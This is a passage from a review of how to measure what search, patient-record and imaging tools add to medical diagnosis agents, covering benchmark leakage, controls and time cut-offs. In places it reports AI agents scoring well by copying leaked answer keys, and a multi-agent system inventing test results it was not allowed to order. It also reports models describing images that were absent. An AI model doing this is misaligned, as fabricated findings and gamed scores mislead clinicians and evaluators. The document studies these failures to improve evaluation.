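Wang and colleagues also tested three commercial agents on the first 100 questions of MedQA. For 60 of them, Google's Gemini Deep Research visited pages that contained both the question and its answer. Yet it scored 99% with search and 97% without.

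The leakage rate measures how often an agent could have copied an answer, including on questions it would have answered correctly anyway. Gemini already got 97 questions right, so leaks could barely raise its score. On a benchmark where it scored 30% without search, leaks at the same rate could raise its score by tens of points.

Checking one website isn't enough to tell whether search found the answer key. In 2025, Han and colleagues found that agents from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic almost never retrieved a page from Hugging Face. But medical exam questions are also on flashcard sites, forums and the sites of exam-preparation companies.

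Valyu Deep Research, an agent that draws on curated sources such as PubMed, had no leaks on the MedQA questions. But the researchers found leaks for most of the 100 questions they gave it from PubMedQA, a benchmark made from PubMed abstracts (the paper's main text gives 78%, its appendix 65%). A specialist search collection therefore prevents leaks only if it excludes the benchmark's source material.

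### Comparing the remedies

| Remedy | What it does | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Blocked sites | Stops the agent from opening known copies of the test | Copies on other sites |
| Fixed offline collection | Keeps out pages published later and gives every arm the same documents | Test material already in the collection |
| Newly written or private cases | Reduces the chance that a copy exists | Online sources of new cases, and copies made after the first use |
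| Diagnoses stripped from retrieved text | Stops the agent from copying the name of a disease | Descriptions that identify a disease without naming it |
| Published search logs | Let other researchers look for leaks | Leaks that nobody looks for |

Some developers combine several of these methods. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 describes Anthropic's procedure for HLE. Anthropic blocks websites known to discuss the benchmark, in search results and when the model opens a page. Another model then reads every transcript for signs of a leak, and Anthropic marks the answer wrong if a leak is confirmed.

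Marking a leaked answer wrong is simple but too harsh, because the model might have found the answer anyway. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, reports a better test on BrowseComp, a benchmark of difficult web research. An improved detector flagged 11 answers. Anthropic blocked the leaks and reran those questions, and the model still got 8 right. Claude Sonnet 4.6 got 5 of 11 right in the same test. Marking all 22 answers wrong would have rejected 13 that the models could reach without the leaks.

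Some researchers block pages by date instead of by site, so that the agent sees only what was online before the benchmark came out. Search engines' date filters are imperfect. Perplexity's, for example, relies on the dates attached to pages and may not filter undated pages. El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval* that these filters are not enough for a credible test, and recommend stronger safeguards or a saved copy of the web from a known date.

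Researchers have more control over what a model can find when it searches a fixed collection of documents instead of the live web. *BrowseComp-Plus* (2025) pairs each question with human-checked documents, some that help answer it and others that only look relevant. Researchers can search such a collection for the benchmark's own text before the test starts, which is impossible with the live web, but the test is then less realistic.

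New cases can still have sources on the web. *LiveClin* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) uses recent peer-reviewed case reports and is updated twice a year, while *LiveMedBench* collects cases from online medical communities every week. These regular updates make it less likely that a model trained on the cases, but an agent with live search could still find the original report or discussion.

Unpublished hospital cases avoid that problem, but other researchers can't check results on cases they aren't allowed to see. A live search engine also receives whatever the agent types, so a query containing a real patient's details may breach the patient's privacy as well as expose the case.

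*DeepLens Diagnosis Agent* (Bayeshi, Kocaman and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that summarizes the articles it finds in a note that may not contain disease names, citations or links. Its search queries may not include the patient's exact age, specific years, or the names of people and institutions. The developers adopted these rules mainly to protect privacy and to keep citations from influencing the diagnosis too much, but the rules also make it harder to find and copy a published version of the case. However, learning the name of an unfamiliar disease is one of the main reasons to search, so a test that removes disease names from the results may understate what search would add in a clinic.

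Publishing search logs lets other researchers find leaks that the developers missed. Tongyi's complete logs made the calculations in this section possible, whereas Gemini provides only the addresses it visited and summaries of what it found. But logs usually contain the test questions, so publishing them can create new leaks. Han and colleagues warn about this and suggest that developers of commercial agents could release summaries instead. Benchmark developers often add a unique string of characters to their files so that AI companies can recognize the files and exclude them from training data, but Han and colleagues found that some people had removed the string before uploading their own copies.

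### When the source article is medical literature

Benchmarks made from journal cases, such as Nori and colleagues' SDBench, pose a harder problem. An agent that finds the original article has found the answer key, but a doctor might also legitimately read that article when treating another patient with the same disease.

When a test uses a published case, the agent should be able to find reports about other patients but not the report of that case, which would leak the answer. A doctor can look up similar cases, but can't look up a published diagnosis for a patient who is still undiagnosed.

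Wang and colleagues' detectors could miss the published article that a case came from. SDBench reveals most findings only on request, so the opening description may share little text with that article. The judge for explicit answers requires a word-for-word match and treats other medical literature as legitimate, so it would probably not flag an article that describes the same patient in different words and names the disease. Researchers who use published cases need to check each log for the source article by its title and journal reference.

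Blocking only the journal's own page is not enough, because a PubMed abstract, a letter to the editor, a blog post or a video about the case can also contain the diagnosis.

Blocking the source article and pages about it shows how much of the gain from search comes from finding the patient's own case. If an agent diagnoses 50 of 100 published cases without search, 58 with search but those pages blocked, and 68 with unrestricted search, then about 8 points of the gain come from general medical knowledge and the other 10 from finding the case itself.

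If a disease is very rare, blocking the source article can remove knowledge that a doctor with a later patient could legitimately use. The article might be the first description of the disease, or the only one that explains how to recognize it. For such diseases, researchers can leave the article available and write a new case about a different patient, with a different age, history and test results. An agent that finds the article then has to decide whether the description fits the new patient, as a doctor would.

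## Measuring the gain from access to the patient's record

A record tool supplies facts about one patient that would help almost any system, so it is hard to separate the value of the tool from the value of the facts. Hospital staff also write the diagnosis into the record, so a model can find the answer there instead of working it out.

### From a question to a query

The backbone in the example of the 71-year-old woman asked for her blood results in ordinary language, and a text-to-SQL tool turned the request into a database query. Ziletti, D'Ambrosi and colleagues (2026), in *ASCENT*, describe a system of this kind that the drug company Bayer uses to analyze clinical data. For a database in its original layout, it works as follows:

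1. Schema: the tool retrieves a description of the database, with its tables, its columns and some sample values.
2. Draft: a language model works out which patients and dates the question concerns. It then writes the SQL, with placeholders where medical terms belong.
3. Codes: a second program replaces each placeholder with the codes that this database uses. The format matters, since some databases store disease codes without the dot.
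4. Execution: the database runs the query. If it returns an error message, the tool repairs the query and tries again.

Suppose the backbone wants the woman's first BNP result from today's visit. In an invented database where BNP has the code L2210, the query might be:

```sql
SELECT l.value, l.unit, l.taken_at
FROM lab_results AS l
JOIN visits AS v ON v.patient_id = l.patient_id
WHERE v.visit_id = 5182
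  AND l.test_code = 'L2210'
  AND l.taken_at >= v.arrived_at
  AND l.reported_at <= '2026-03-02 11:00'
ORDER BY l.taken_at
LIMIT 1;
```

The join connects today's visit to every blood result that has the same patient number. The first time filter drops samples taken before she arrived. The second drops results that the laboratory reported after 11:00, when the diagnosis is due. The last two lines sort the remaining results from oldest to newest and keep the first. The query returns 640 pg/mL, several times the upper limit.

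Suppose the tool leaves out the line with the arrival time. The query still runs, but it returns the oldest BNP result on file, 62 pg/mL, from a check-up a year before her heart attack. The result is real, from the right patient and in the right unit. A model that mistakes it for today's result will rank heart failure lower.

Automatic repair can't catch this mistake, because the database reports no error. Ziletti and colleagues saw similar failures during ten weeks of real use, when queries with the wrong date, unit or patient group returned plausible results. Some queries counted billing records instead of hospital stays. An empty result may mean either that nobody did the test or that the query used the wrong code.

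A test of record queries therefore has to specify precisely what answer it expects. *MedAgentBench*, a set of 300 record-keeping tasks by Jiang, Black and colleagues (2025), includes a question about a patient's latest magnesium level. The instructions give the current time, the code for magnesium, the unit and a 24-hour limit, and the model must answer −1 if there is no measurement in that period.

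### Right data, right request, right diagnosis

Papers on record tools report three different results, sometimes under the single word "accuracy":

- whether the query returned the data that the model asked for
- whether the model asked for the data that the case required
- whether the diagnosis was more often correct

*MedAgentBench* covers the first. Its best model, from 2024, answered 85% of the retrieval questions correctly, but none of them asked for a diagnosis.

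An invented example shows how the three fit together. In each of 100 cases, the diagnosis depends on one fact in the record. The backbone is right in 90% of cases when it has the fact and in 50% when it doesn't.

| What happened | Cases | Correct diagnoses |
|---|---|---|
| The model asked, and the query returned the fact | 70 | 63 |
| The model asked, but the query failed | 10 | 5 |
| The model never asked | 20 | 10 |
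| Total | 100 | 78 |

In this example, the model missed 4 diagnoses because queries failed and 8 because it never requested the facts it needed. A perfect text-to-SQL tool would therefore raise accuracy from 78% to 82%, and most of the remaining loss would come from what the model chose to ask. The example assumes that a failed query returns nothing, but a believable wrong value could do more harm. Researchers can do the same breakdown for a real system if they save each request, the SQL and the rows returned, and have a clinician mark the facts that each case required.

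Some benchmarks don't allow this breakdown. In *Are LLMs Ready to Assist Physicians?*, Du, Yu and colleagues (2026) score tool use only by the final response, because they reason that a response with correct values must have come from correct tool calls. This scoring doesn't penalize a model for finding the facts by an unexpected route, but a low score doesn't show whether the error was in the query, the request or the medical reasoning.

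Better requests don't always lead to better diagnoses. In a study published in *Nature* in June 2026, Ferber and colleagues compared the MIRA agent with four board-certified physicians on 311 emergency patients. MIRA requested 51% of the blood tests on file, while the physicians requested 28%. MIRA's diagnoses were correct 87.8% of the time, compared with 78.1% for the physicians. The additional data may have helped MIRA, but the agent and the physicians differed in many other ways.

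*MIMIC-Note-Extract* (Schwethelm, Kuntzer and colleagues, 2026) checked whether agents had obtained at least one result from every group of blood tests relevant to the disease. When the researchers raised the reasoning setting of Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, a small Google model, this coverage fell from 79% to 47% in pancreatitis cases, but accuracy over all diseases rose from 81.9% to 84.2%. For this one model, a count of requested tests was therefore a poor substitute for diagnostic accuracy.

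### Fair controls for record access

In the invented example, the model would score 50% with no access to the record and 78% with the record tool, so a paper could report a gain of 28 points. The same model would score 90% if someone pasted the decisive fact into the prompt, which is 12 points higher than with the tool. Only the second comparison measures how well the tool delivers facts.

Three controls give the backbone the facts without the tool:

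| Control arm | What goes into the prompt | What the comparison with the record tool shows |
|---|---|---|
| Pasted facts | The facts that matter for this patient | How much accuracy the model loses by having to find them |
| Whole chart | Everything the tool could reach | Whether selecting data works better than reading all of it |
| Fixed summary | The same fields for every patient, such as past illnesses, medicines and today's results | Whether choosing data case by case works better than a standard printout |

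The full-information arm described earlier uses pasted facts, and the person who selects them can reveal the diagnosis through that choice. If a clinician who has seen the reference diagnosis pastes in only a BNP level, the selection suggests heart failure. One remedy is to paste in exactly what the agent's queries returned when it ran on the same case. If the backbone model then does as well as the agent, the step-by-step querying added nothing beyond the data it fetched.

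Giving the model the whole chart is practical for a short hospital visit but less so for a long history. The 100 patients in *MedAgentBench* have 785,207 entries from about five years, or nearly 7,900 each. A chart of that size may exceed the backbone model's context window or make the useful entries hard to find. In that case, the fixed summary is the more realistic comparison, since a hospital could produce one from an ordinary database report, without an agent. Whoever designs the summary should choose its fields before seeing the cases.

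More facts may not help if the prompt already contains the most informative ones. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Incremental Diagnostic Value of Clinical Information for Large Language Models*, gave three models from 2024 and 2025 the written imaging findings of 301 patients with liver, lung or breast disease, and then added the patient's history and key blood results in two steps. With everything added, DeepSeek-R1's correct diagnoses rose from 69 to 77 of the 101 liver patients, while GPT-4o's fell from 68 to 66 of the 92 lung patients. None of the changes was statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons. But all three models diagnosed 7 or 8 more liver patients correctly, and a sample of 101 is too small to rule out a real gain of that size.

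A badly designed control can also exaggerate the value of the record. In *On-premise medical AI agents for reliable clinical decision-making*, Zhang, Wölflein and colleagues (2026) tested an agent on 551 cases from MIMIC-IV, the Boston hospital database, with and without the documented history of the illness. Accuracy fell from 90.6% to 70.2% when they withheld the history from the simulated patient, which could then invent answers. They intended this as a stress test. The 20-point drop overstates the value of the history because it combines the loss of true facts with the effect of false ones. A better control would have the simulated patient reply "I don't know".

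### When the query tool matters less than the loop

The evaluation of ASCENT shows how much the choice of control matters even when every arm can access the database. Ziletti and colleagues wrote questions that each contain a trap. One asks for the cervical-cancer screening rate among adult women, and a correct query has to exclude women who no longer have a cervix. The questions require analyzing groups of patients, so the results measure the quality of queries, not the accuracy of diagnoses for individual patients.

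The baseline was a fixed pipeline that wrote the SQL, filled in the codes, ran the query once and reported the result. The agents could inspect the database, run trial queries and revise them. The evaluation used 156 questions on a database in the vendor's own layout (the native schema) and 153 on a version in OMOP, a standard layout for health data.

| System | Native schema | OMOP |
|---|---|---|
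| Fixed pipeline | 50% | 49% |
| Average gain, ten agents using Sonnet 5 or DeepSeek-V4-Pro | +26.7 points (95% CI 18.7 to 35.0) | +20.4 points (95% CI 13.3 to 27.5) |
| Average gain, agents using gpt-oss-120b | −3.0 points (−11.2 to 5.3) | +4.6 points (−2.0 to 11.3) |

The researchers then took the specialized text-to-SQL tools away from two of the Sonnet 5 agents, so the agents had to write the SQL themselves. On the native schema, one agent went from 75% to 76% and the other from 83% to 81%. On OMOP, they went from 75% to 84% and from 82% to 84%. Removing the tools therefore did no clear harm. The agents made 1.5 to 2.1 times as many tool calls but finished sooner.

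For a strong backbone, most of the gain over the pipeline seems to come from looking at intermediate results and correcting the query. Comparing only the full agent with the fixed pipeline could have made the text-to-SQL tools appear responsible for a gain of more than 20 points. The agents without those tools still had others for reading the schema, looking up codes and running SQL. The text-to-SQL tools also contain their own language models, Claude Opus 4.8 for OMOP and Gemini 3.6 Flash for the native schema, so removing the tools changed which model wrote the SQL as well as how it was written.

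The percentages are a lenient measure of how many queries were correct. An answer passed if LLM judges decided that its logic avoided the one trap in the question, so a query could pass and still be wrong in some other way.

### Gathering facts and being given them

The first large test of record access in diagnosis was MIMIC-CDM, which Hager, Jungmann and colleagues built from MIMIC-IV in 2024. It covers 2,400 patients who came to the emergency department with abdominal pain and had appendicitis, pancreatitis, cholecystitis (an inflamed gallbladder) or diverticulitis (inflamed pouches in the bowel wall). In one setting, the model receives the history, examination, blood results and imaging reports in a single message. In the other, it starts with the history and has to request the rest. Hager and colleagues concluded that the models of the time were not reliable enough to manage complex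 cases on their own.

Bedi, Mlauzi and colleagues (2025), in *The Optimization Paradox in Clinical AI Multi-Agent Systems*, used the same patients to test whether good information gathering leads to good diagnosis. They divided the work into three jobs: requesting tests, labelling each blood result as high, normal or low, and making the diagnosis. They tested eight models at all three jobs on half of the cases. GPT-4o requested tests most efficiently, GPT-4.1 labelled results most accurately, and Gemini 2.0 Flash made the most correct diagnoses. They then combined the best model for each job into a "best of breed" system and ran it on the other half, 1,190 cases.

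| System | Correct diagnoses | Too little information gathered | Invented test results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best of breed | 67.7% | 84 cases | 165 cases |
| Most accurate combination of models | 77.4% | 23 cases | 5 cases |

The best single model, doing all three jobs, scored 75.6%, 8 points more than the system with the best parts.

The problem came from how the two models worked together. GPT-4o, which requested the tests, sometimes stopped before requesting an essential one, most often a scan in pancreatitis. Gemini 2.0 Flash, which made the diagnosis, then tried to order the missing test itself, which the setup didn't allow, and made up a result. The most accurate combination reversed these roles and almost never made up a result.

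The 10-point gap between the two systems is probably a little too large, because the researchers picked the winner from 25 combinations by its score on the same test cases. But the best-of-breed system did worse than 23 of the 25 combinations, so luck in choosing the winner can't explain its poor result.

Across all 34 systems, the information-gathering score did not correlate with diagnostic accuracy. The score is the share of recommended kinds of test divided by the number of tests ordered. It therefore rewards ordering fewer tests as well as being thorough, and a system can raise it by skipping a test that a particular patient needs. All these models are old, and a current model may handle missing data better. Researchers who test a record tool should still count invented results, because an accuracy score misses them whenever the guess happens to be right.

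Newer models do much better on MIMIC-CDM. In Zhang and colleagues' study of on-premise agents, Qwen-3.5 had to request its information and diagnosed 83.8% of the patients correctly. When Schwethelm and colleagues gave six configurations of newer, mid-sized or larger models all the information at once, they scored between 86.7% and 90.4%. The gap suggests that models still lose a few points when they have to gather the information themselves, but this estimate is unreliable because the two studies used different models and scoring rules.

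### How a record gives away the diagnosis

Diagnosis leakage means that the record contains the reference diagnosis, or something that reveals it. A model with a record tool can then score well by reading what a doctor concluded, which inflates the measured gain just as a leaked answer page does in a test of search. It has four common sources:

- The discharge summary, which a doctor writes at the end of the stay, usually states the diagnosis in a section of its own and often repeats it in the account of the treatment.
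- Billing codes name the disease directly. In many benchmarks made from MIMIC-IV they are also the source of the reference diagnosis, so a query that reaches the table of codes returns the answer key.
- Treatments can imply the disease. An order for removal of the appendix leaves little doubt about appendicitis, even if the word appears nowhere.
- Later entries, such as a specialist's note or a repeat scan, may exist only because someone had already made the diagnosis.

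MIMIC-CDM replaces mentions of the main diagnosis with underscores, but a record can still reveal the diagnosis if it mentions a treatment that doctors use for only one disease.

Hindsight is harder to remove from a patient's record than a name. Many benchmarks take the patient's history from the discharge summary because MIMIC-IV has no better source. The history describes the first hours of the illness, but its author wrote it knowing how the case ended. Schwethelm and colleagues warn that such summaries may omit distracting observations and the other diagnoses that doctors considered. Such omissions make the case easier for every arm and may leave a record tool less to add.

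Whether a test result is available can itself be a clue to the diagnosis. Databases of past patients contain only the tests that doctors ordered, so a request for any other test returns "not available". If a heart ultrasound is on file, someone probably suspected heart disease. Researchers can estimate the effect by giving a model only the names of the tests each patient had and measuring how often it guesses the diagnosis.

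Information that a doctor would have had at the time, such as a patient's mention of a scan from another hospital, is not leakage. In the MIRA study, Ferber and colleagues checked 933 conversations and found none in which the simulated patient revealed the diagnosis too early. They separately counted 31 of these conversations in which the patient mentioned earlier tests. Most of these 31 patients had pancreatic cancer, and many of the admissions for that disease were planned. A correct answer in such a case may reflect the model's ability to read old reports more than its ability to diagnose.

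### Setting a time cut-off

The main protection against leakage is a time cut-off. Researchers choose the moment at which the diagnosis is due and hide everything that became available later. For the breathless woman, with a cut-off at 11:00 on March 2, the record might contain these entries:

| Entry | When it became available | Visible to the model? |
|---|---|---|
| Billing code for a heart attack | Six years earlier | Yes |
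| BNP result, sample taken at 8:40 | March 2, 9:35 | Yes |
| Order for a diuretic drip, to remove fluid | March 2, 10:20 | No, because it shows what the doctor had concluded |
| Kidney test result, sample taken at 10:45 | March 2, 11:30 | No |
| Heart ultrasound report | March 2, 15:30 | No |
| Discharge summary | March 7 | No |
| Billing code for heart failure | March 12 | No |

The query earlier in this section filters on the time of the report because a filter on the time of the sample would let through the kidney test result, which nobody had seen by 11:00. Filtering by time is not enough to exclude treatment orders like the one for the diuretic, because a doctor may begin treatment before the cut-off. Researchers have to remove such orders by type. The old billing code can stay, since codes from earlier visits are part of the patient's history.

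The cut-off must apply to every arm and every tool. If the record tool applies the cut-off but the whole-chart arm includes the discharge summary, the whole chart will appear to help more than the tool.

Published benchmarks use rougher versions. According to the supplement to the MIRA paper, the system returns only the earliest measurement of each test, so that the patient appears not yet treated. This works well for blood tests that everyone has on arrival, but if a patient's first scan was on the third day, the agent receives it as though it had been available at the start. Du and colleagues avoid this problem by freezing the whole record at one moment.

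The reference diagnosis should also suit the cut-off. In the *Peer Review File* for the MIRA paper, a referee objected that a discharge diagnosis may rest on data that nobody had at first contact, and suggested that independent emergency physicians agree on a diagnosis from the early data alone. Zhang and colleagues found errors of this kind when they reviewed cases that their on-premise agent got wrong with high consistency. In one case, the agent diagnosed a heart attack, but the reference was Takotsubo syndrome, a temporary weakness of the heart muscle that can look the same at first. The benchmark scored the agent's answer as wrong even though it fit the early evidence.

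A mismatch like this lowers the score of every arm that stays within the cut-off. It also rewards leakage, because a tool that can reach later entries will find the later diagnosis.

### MIMIC-Note-Extract as an example

Schwethelm and colleagues' benchmark combines most of these choices. They used rules and language models to turn 300,720 discharge summaries into tables, then drew 10,000 cases covering 19 diseases. The agent starts with the patient's age, sex and main complaint.

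| Choice | Effect on the measurement |
|---|---|
| Five tools: patient record, physical examination, laboratory, imaging, and clinical studies such as heart tracings | The agent names an item and the tool looks it up, so the test is of requests and reasoning, not of writing SQL |
| Ten rounds of tool calls, after which the agent must give a diagnosis | Few cases should end without an answer |
| Fields with diagnostic interpretation removed | The agent can't copy a conclusion from those fields |
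| The 19 possible diagnoses listed in the prompt | The task is to choose from a list |
| Substring scoring | The answer counts if it contains the expected name |

The last two choices depend on each other. A substring rule could reject "acute heart failure" for the breathless woman because the list has "heart failure exacerbation", although the two mean nearly the same. Supplying the list shows the agent the expected wording, but it also makes the diagnosis easier, because only about five of the 19 diseases would commonly explain her symptoms.

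The protection against leakage is careful but incomplete. In the full-information test, the researchers can leave out findings from the day of discharge by using a column that marks when each physical examination took place. They can't apply a cut-off by the hour to anything taken from the summaries, because the developers of MIMIC removed explicit dates and times when they de-identified the notes. Imaging reports keep the radiologist's wording, which can include a diagnosis. That counts as leakage if the emergency doctor wouldn't have had the report in time.

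The paper gives accuracy for the same models in two settings, of which these are four:

| Model | Given everything (MIMIC-CDM, 4 diseases) | As an agent (19 diseases) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 88.7% | 87.9% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 86.7% | 83.7% |
| Qwen3.6 35B, reasoning off | 90.4% | 83.6% |
| Qwen3.5 2B | 82.0% | 51.3% |

The two columns describe different patients and different numbers of possible diseases, so the drops between them, less than 1 point for Gemini 3.5 Flash and almost 7 for Qwen3.6, reflect the difficulty of the extra 15 diseases as well as that of gathering facts. The smallest model's fall of 31 points is probably due in part to trouble using the tools, since 31% of its requests were repeats or exceeded the limits, and another 8% were malformed.

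To measure how much worse models diagnose when they must gather the facts themselves, researchers would also have to give each model everything about the same 10,000 patients. A third arm, in which models receive a fixed summary, would be useful because the agents' first steps were nearly always the same. Every model read the patient record in at least 89% of cases and requested a physical examination in at least 92%. A summary could supply both without any tool. The agents were more selective about their other requests. Gemini 3.5 Flash requested a clinical study, usually a heart tracing, in 99.6% of heart attacks but in only 2% to 8% of abdominal and skin diseases. Any advantage the agents had over models given the summary would have to come from selective requests like these.

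## Measuring the gain from image-analysis tools

Many backbones can examine an image themselves, so an imaging tool may only repeat information the model can already get from the image. The tool may also be able to make the diagnosis by itself, which could make the language model unnecessary. A fair test has to allow for both possibilities.

### What an imaging tool returns

Fallahpour, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *MedRAX*, describe an agent that interprets chest X-rays with the help of specialist programs. Li, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *EATS*, later used six of its tools:

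| Tool | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier | Image | A score for each of 18 findings |
| Diagnosis model (CheXagent) | Image and a written prompt | Findings or a diagnosis, in words |
| Report generator | Image | Findings and a conclusion, in words |
| Segmentation model | Image and a list of organs | An outline of each organ |
| Phrase-grounding model | Image and a phrase | Coordinates of a box around the finding |
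| Question-answering model (LLaVA-Med) | Question, with or without an image | An answer in words |

In one of Fallahpour and colleagues' examples, a user asks the agent to show where the main disease is. The backbone calls the classifier, which scores pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs) at 95% and atelectasis (collapsed lung tissue) at 86%. The backbone then sends the phrase "pleural effusion" to the phrase-grounding model, which returns the coordinates of a box.

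Each kind of output can mislead a language model. A score of 0.88 for fluid shouldn't be treated as an 88% chance of fluid unless someone has checked the scores against real outcomes. A text-only model can do little with an outline until a program turns it into a measurement, such as the width of the heart relative to the chest. A written answer is the easiest to use, but it may be based on the wording of the question rather than the image.

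### Five arms for an imaging tool

Suppose researchers test an X-ray tool on patients with breathlessness and get these invented results:

| Arm | What it uses | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Case text only | Backbone with the written description | 60% |
| Image given directly | Backbone with the description and the X-ray | 66% |
| Tool alone | The tool's output, turned into a diagnosis by a fixed rule | 74% |
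| Model plus tool | Backbone with the description, the X-ray and the tool | 72% |
| Radiologist's report | Backbone with the description, the X-ray and a written report | 81% |

The X-ray is worth 6 points to the backbone, and the tool adds another 6. A paper that used the text-only arm as its baseline could report a gain of 12 points, but half of that comes from letting the model see the image. (The OpenManus vision tool had a similar problem, since it looked much better against another agent than against Llama-4, which could read the images itself.)

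The tool alone scores 74%, which is higher than the complete system's score. The language model must sometimes reject the tool's correct findings. A hospital with these results should use the tool without the language model. Combining them is worthwhile only if the combination scores higher than both the tool alone and the language model alone.

Researchers should decide in advance how the tool-alone arm turns scores into a diagnosis, for example by choosing the disease with the highest score. A classifier can't name a disease outside its list, so researchers should also report the comparison with the tool alone separately for cases whose diagnosis is on that list.

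The 9-point gap between the tool and the radiologist's report suggests how much a better tool could add. But the report can reveal the diagnosis if the radiologist knew the patient's later results or wrote the diagnosis in the conclusion. A fairer comparison has a radiologist describe the same image without knowing the later results or giving a diagnosis.

Another way to estimate the benefit of better tools is to simulate perfect ones. *How Well Can Modern LLMs Act as Agent Cores in Radiology Environments?* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2024) gave agents simulated tools that always worked. The best of five models completed only 69% of the easiest tasks and 33% of the hardest. More accurate tools would not have prevented these failures. The models often made plausible plans but passed the wrong data from one tool to the next, or failed to combine the results into a correct answer.

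### Questions that need no image

A text-only control gives the model the same questions without the images. If the model does almost as well, the benchmark is a poor test of how well it reads images, and an imaging tool can do little to raise its score.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *MedQA-MM*, ran this control on 7,706 multiple-choice questions from six medical image datasets. (They are a different group from the one that studied search-time contamination.) They averaged the results of 13 configurations of open models, then built a set of 1,000 questions that are harder to answer without the image:

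| What the model received | All 7,706 questions | Filtered set of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Question, options and image | 62.6% | 26.6% |
| Question and options | 54.0% | 5.2% |
| Image and options | 43.8% | 28.5% |
| Options only | 29.7% | 12.3% |

On the full set, adding the image raised the score by only 8.7 points. Some of the text-only score is legitimate, because a patient's history often points to the diagnosis, but some comes from badly written questions. In 306 questions the correct option was noticeably longer or more specific than the others, and accuracy fell by 6.6 points when the researchers edited the options to remove this clue.

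The filtered set has the opposite bias. A score of 5.2% is far below the 20% expected from guessing among five options, so the filter probably kept many questions whose text leads models to a wrong answer. The image adds 21 points on this set, and an imaging tool might also look more useful there than on ordinary questions.

Stronger models can also do well without images. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) tested four models, including Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1, on six benchmarks, three of them medical. Without images, the models kept 70% to 80% of their normal accuracy on average. This ratio exaggerates how well models do without images when guesses are often right. A model that scores 60% on yes-or-no questions with the image and 50% without it has kept 83% of its accuracy, although random guessing would also score 50%. The difference in percentage points, reported next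 to the score expected from guessing, is easier to interpret.

The prompt also affects the no-image control. When Asadi and colleagues removed images without telling the models, the models often described images that did not exist. When they told GPT-5.1 that there was no image and asked it to guess, its accuracy fell. Removing the image without telling the model keeps the prompt the same in both arms, so it better estimates how much of the normal score the model can achieve without the image. Researchers should report which version they used.

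A model can also learn patterns in a benchmark's questions. Asadi and colleagues trained a small text-only model on the public training questions of ReXVQA, a chest X-ray benchmark, with the images removed. On the test questions, it scored higher than every leading model they compared it with and beat radiologists by more than 10% on average. An imaging tool trained on a benchmark's questions could therefore score well without analyzing the images.

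Researchers can test whether a gain depends on what the image shows by substituting the wrong image. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) reports that on 100 questions from the pathology benchmark PathVQA, a model trained without images scored 56% with the correct images and 65% with shuffled ones. To test an X-ray tool, researchers can give the language model the correct X-ray and give the tool another patient's. If most of the gain remains, it didn't come from the tool's analysis of this patient.

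Some benchmarks avoid the problem. On the multiple-choice questions in *RadImageNet-VQA* (2025), models without the images fell to 25%, the score expected from guessing.

### Adding the patient's history

A model may also need text to interpret an image. Asiri, Ishaqui and colleagues (2026), in *A Comparative Assessment of ChatGPT, Gemini, and DeepSeek Accuracy*, gave three 2025 models 138 cases from a textbook series, first as an image alone and then as the same image with a brief history:

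| Model | Image alone | Image and history | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (GPT-5) | 50.7% | 80.4% | +29.7 points |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 39.9% | 72.5% | +32.6 points |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 30.4% | 75.4% | +44.9 points |

The study did not test ChatGPT on the history alone, so it can show how much adding the history to the image helped, but not how much the image would add to the history. If ChatGPT would have scored 75% from the history alone, the image added about 5 points. If it would have scored 40%, the image added 40. Anyone planning to add an imaging tool needs to know how much the image adds to the history, because most patients come with a history.

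The models always answered from the image alone first, so some of the improvement could come from a second attempt at the same case. Asiri and colleagues acknowledge that the models may also have seen the textbook in training. Gemini's overall totals also don't match the paper's breakdown by organ system. The overall totals are 55 correct answers from the image alone and 100 with the history, but the breakdown adds up to 112 and 115. According to the breakdown, the history helped Gemini by only 3 cases. DeepSeek's overall totals match its breakdown.

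### Chest X-ray agents

Fallahpour and colleagues tested MedRAX with GPT-4o, a 2024 model that accepts images, as the backbone. They reported GPT-4o alone and CheXagent alone as well, so their results include three of the five arms:

| Test | GPT-4o alone | CheXagent alone | MedRAX |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChestAgentBench | 56.4% | 39.5% | 63.1% |
| Rad-Restruct | 53.9% | 57.1% | 68.7% |
| SLAKE | 85.4% | 78.1% | 82.9% |
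| OpenI | 51.1% | 59.0% | 52.6% |

ChestAgentBench has 2,500 six-option questions that GPT-4o wrote from 675 published cases. The other three sets are parts of CheXbench, a benchmark from CheXagent's developers.

On the first two tests, the agent beat both GPT-4o and CheXagent. On SLAKE, the tools lowered GPT-4o's score by 2.5 points. On OpenI, where guessing would give 50%, the agent beat GPT-4o by 1.5 points but scored 6.4 points below CheXagent, one of its tools.

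The paper gives MedRAX an overall CheXbench score of 68.1%, ahead of CheXagent's 64.7%. Both scores weight the benchmark's three parts equally, although OpenI has 380 of the 618 questions. The percentages imply that Rad-Restruct has 115 and SLAKE 123. If every question counts equally, CheXagent scores about 62.4% and MedRAX about 61.7%, so the MedRAX agent did no better overall than CheXagent, one of its tools.

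Fallahpour and colleagues did not remove the tools one at a time, so the gains can't be attributed to particular tools. *CXRAgent* (2025), which describes another chest X-ray agent, compares results with and without the tools as a group. The tools generally helped, but when the agent used their output unchecked, its accuracy at recognizing the view from which an X-ray was taken fell from 86.6% to 83.6%.

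Li and colleagues ran the MedRAX tools with newer backbones on ChestAgentBench. The results for GPT-4o are from the original paper:

| Backbone | Alone | With tools | With tools and memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 56.4% | 63.1% | Not tested |
| Qwen3-VL 32B | 63.1% | 64.0% | 65.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | 82.4% | 83.1% | 85.7% |

The tools added 6.7 points to GPT-4o's score but only 0.7 points (about 18 of 2,500 questions) to GPT-5.5's. GPT-5.5 had fewer errors to correct, but the tools also removed a smaller share of them, about 4% compared with 15% for GPT-4o. The gain measured with an older model is therefore a poor guide to what the same tools would add to a current one.

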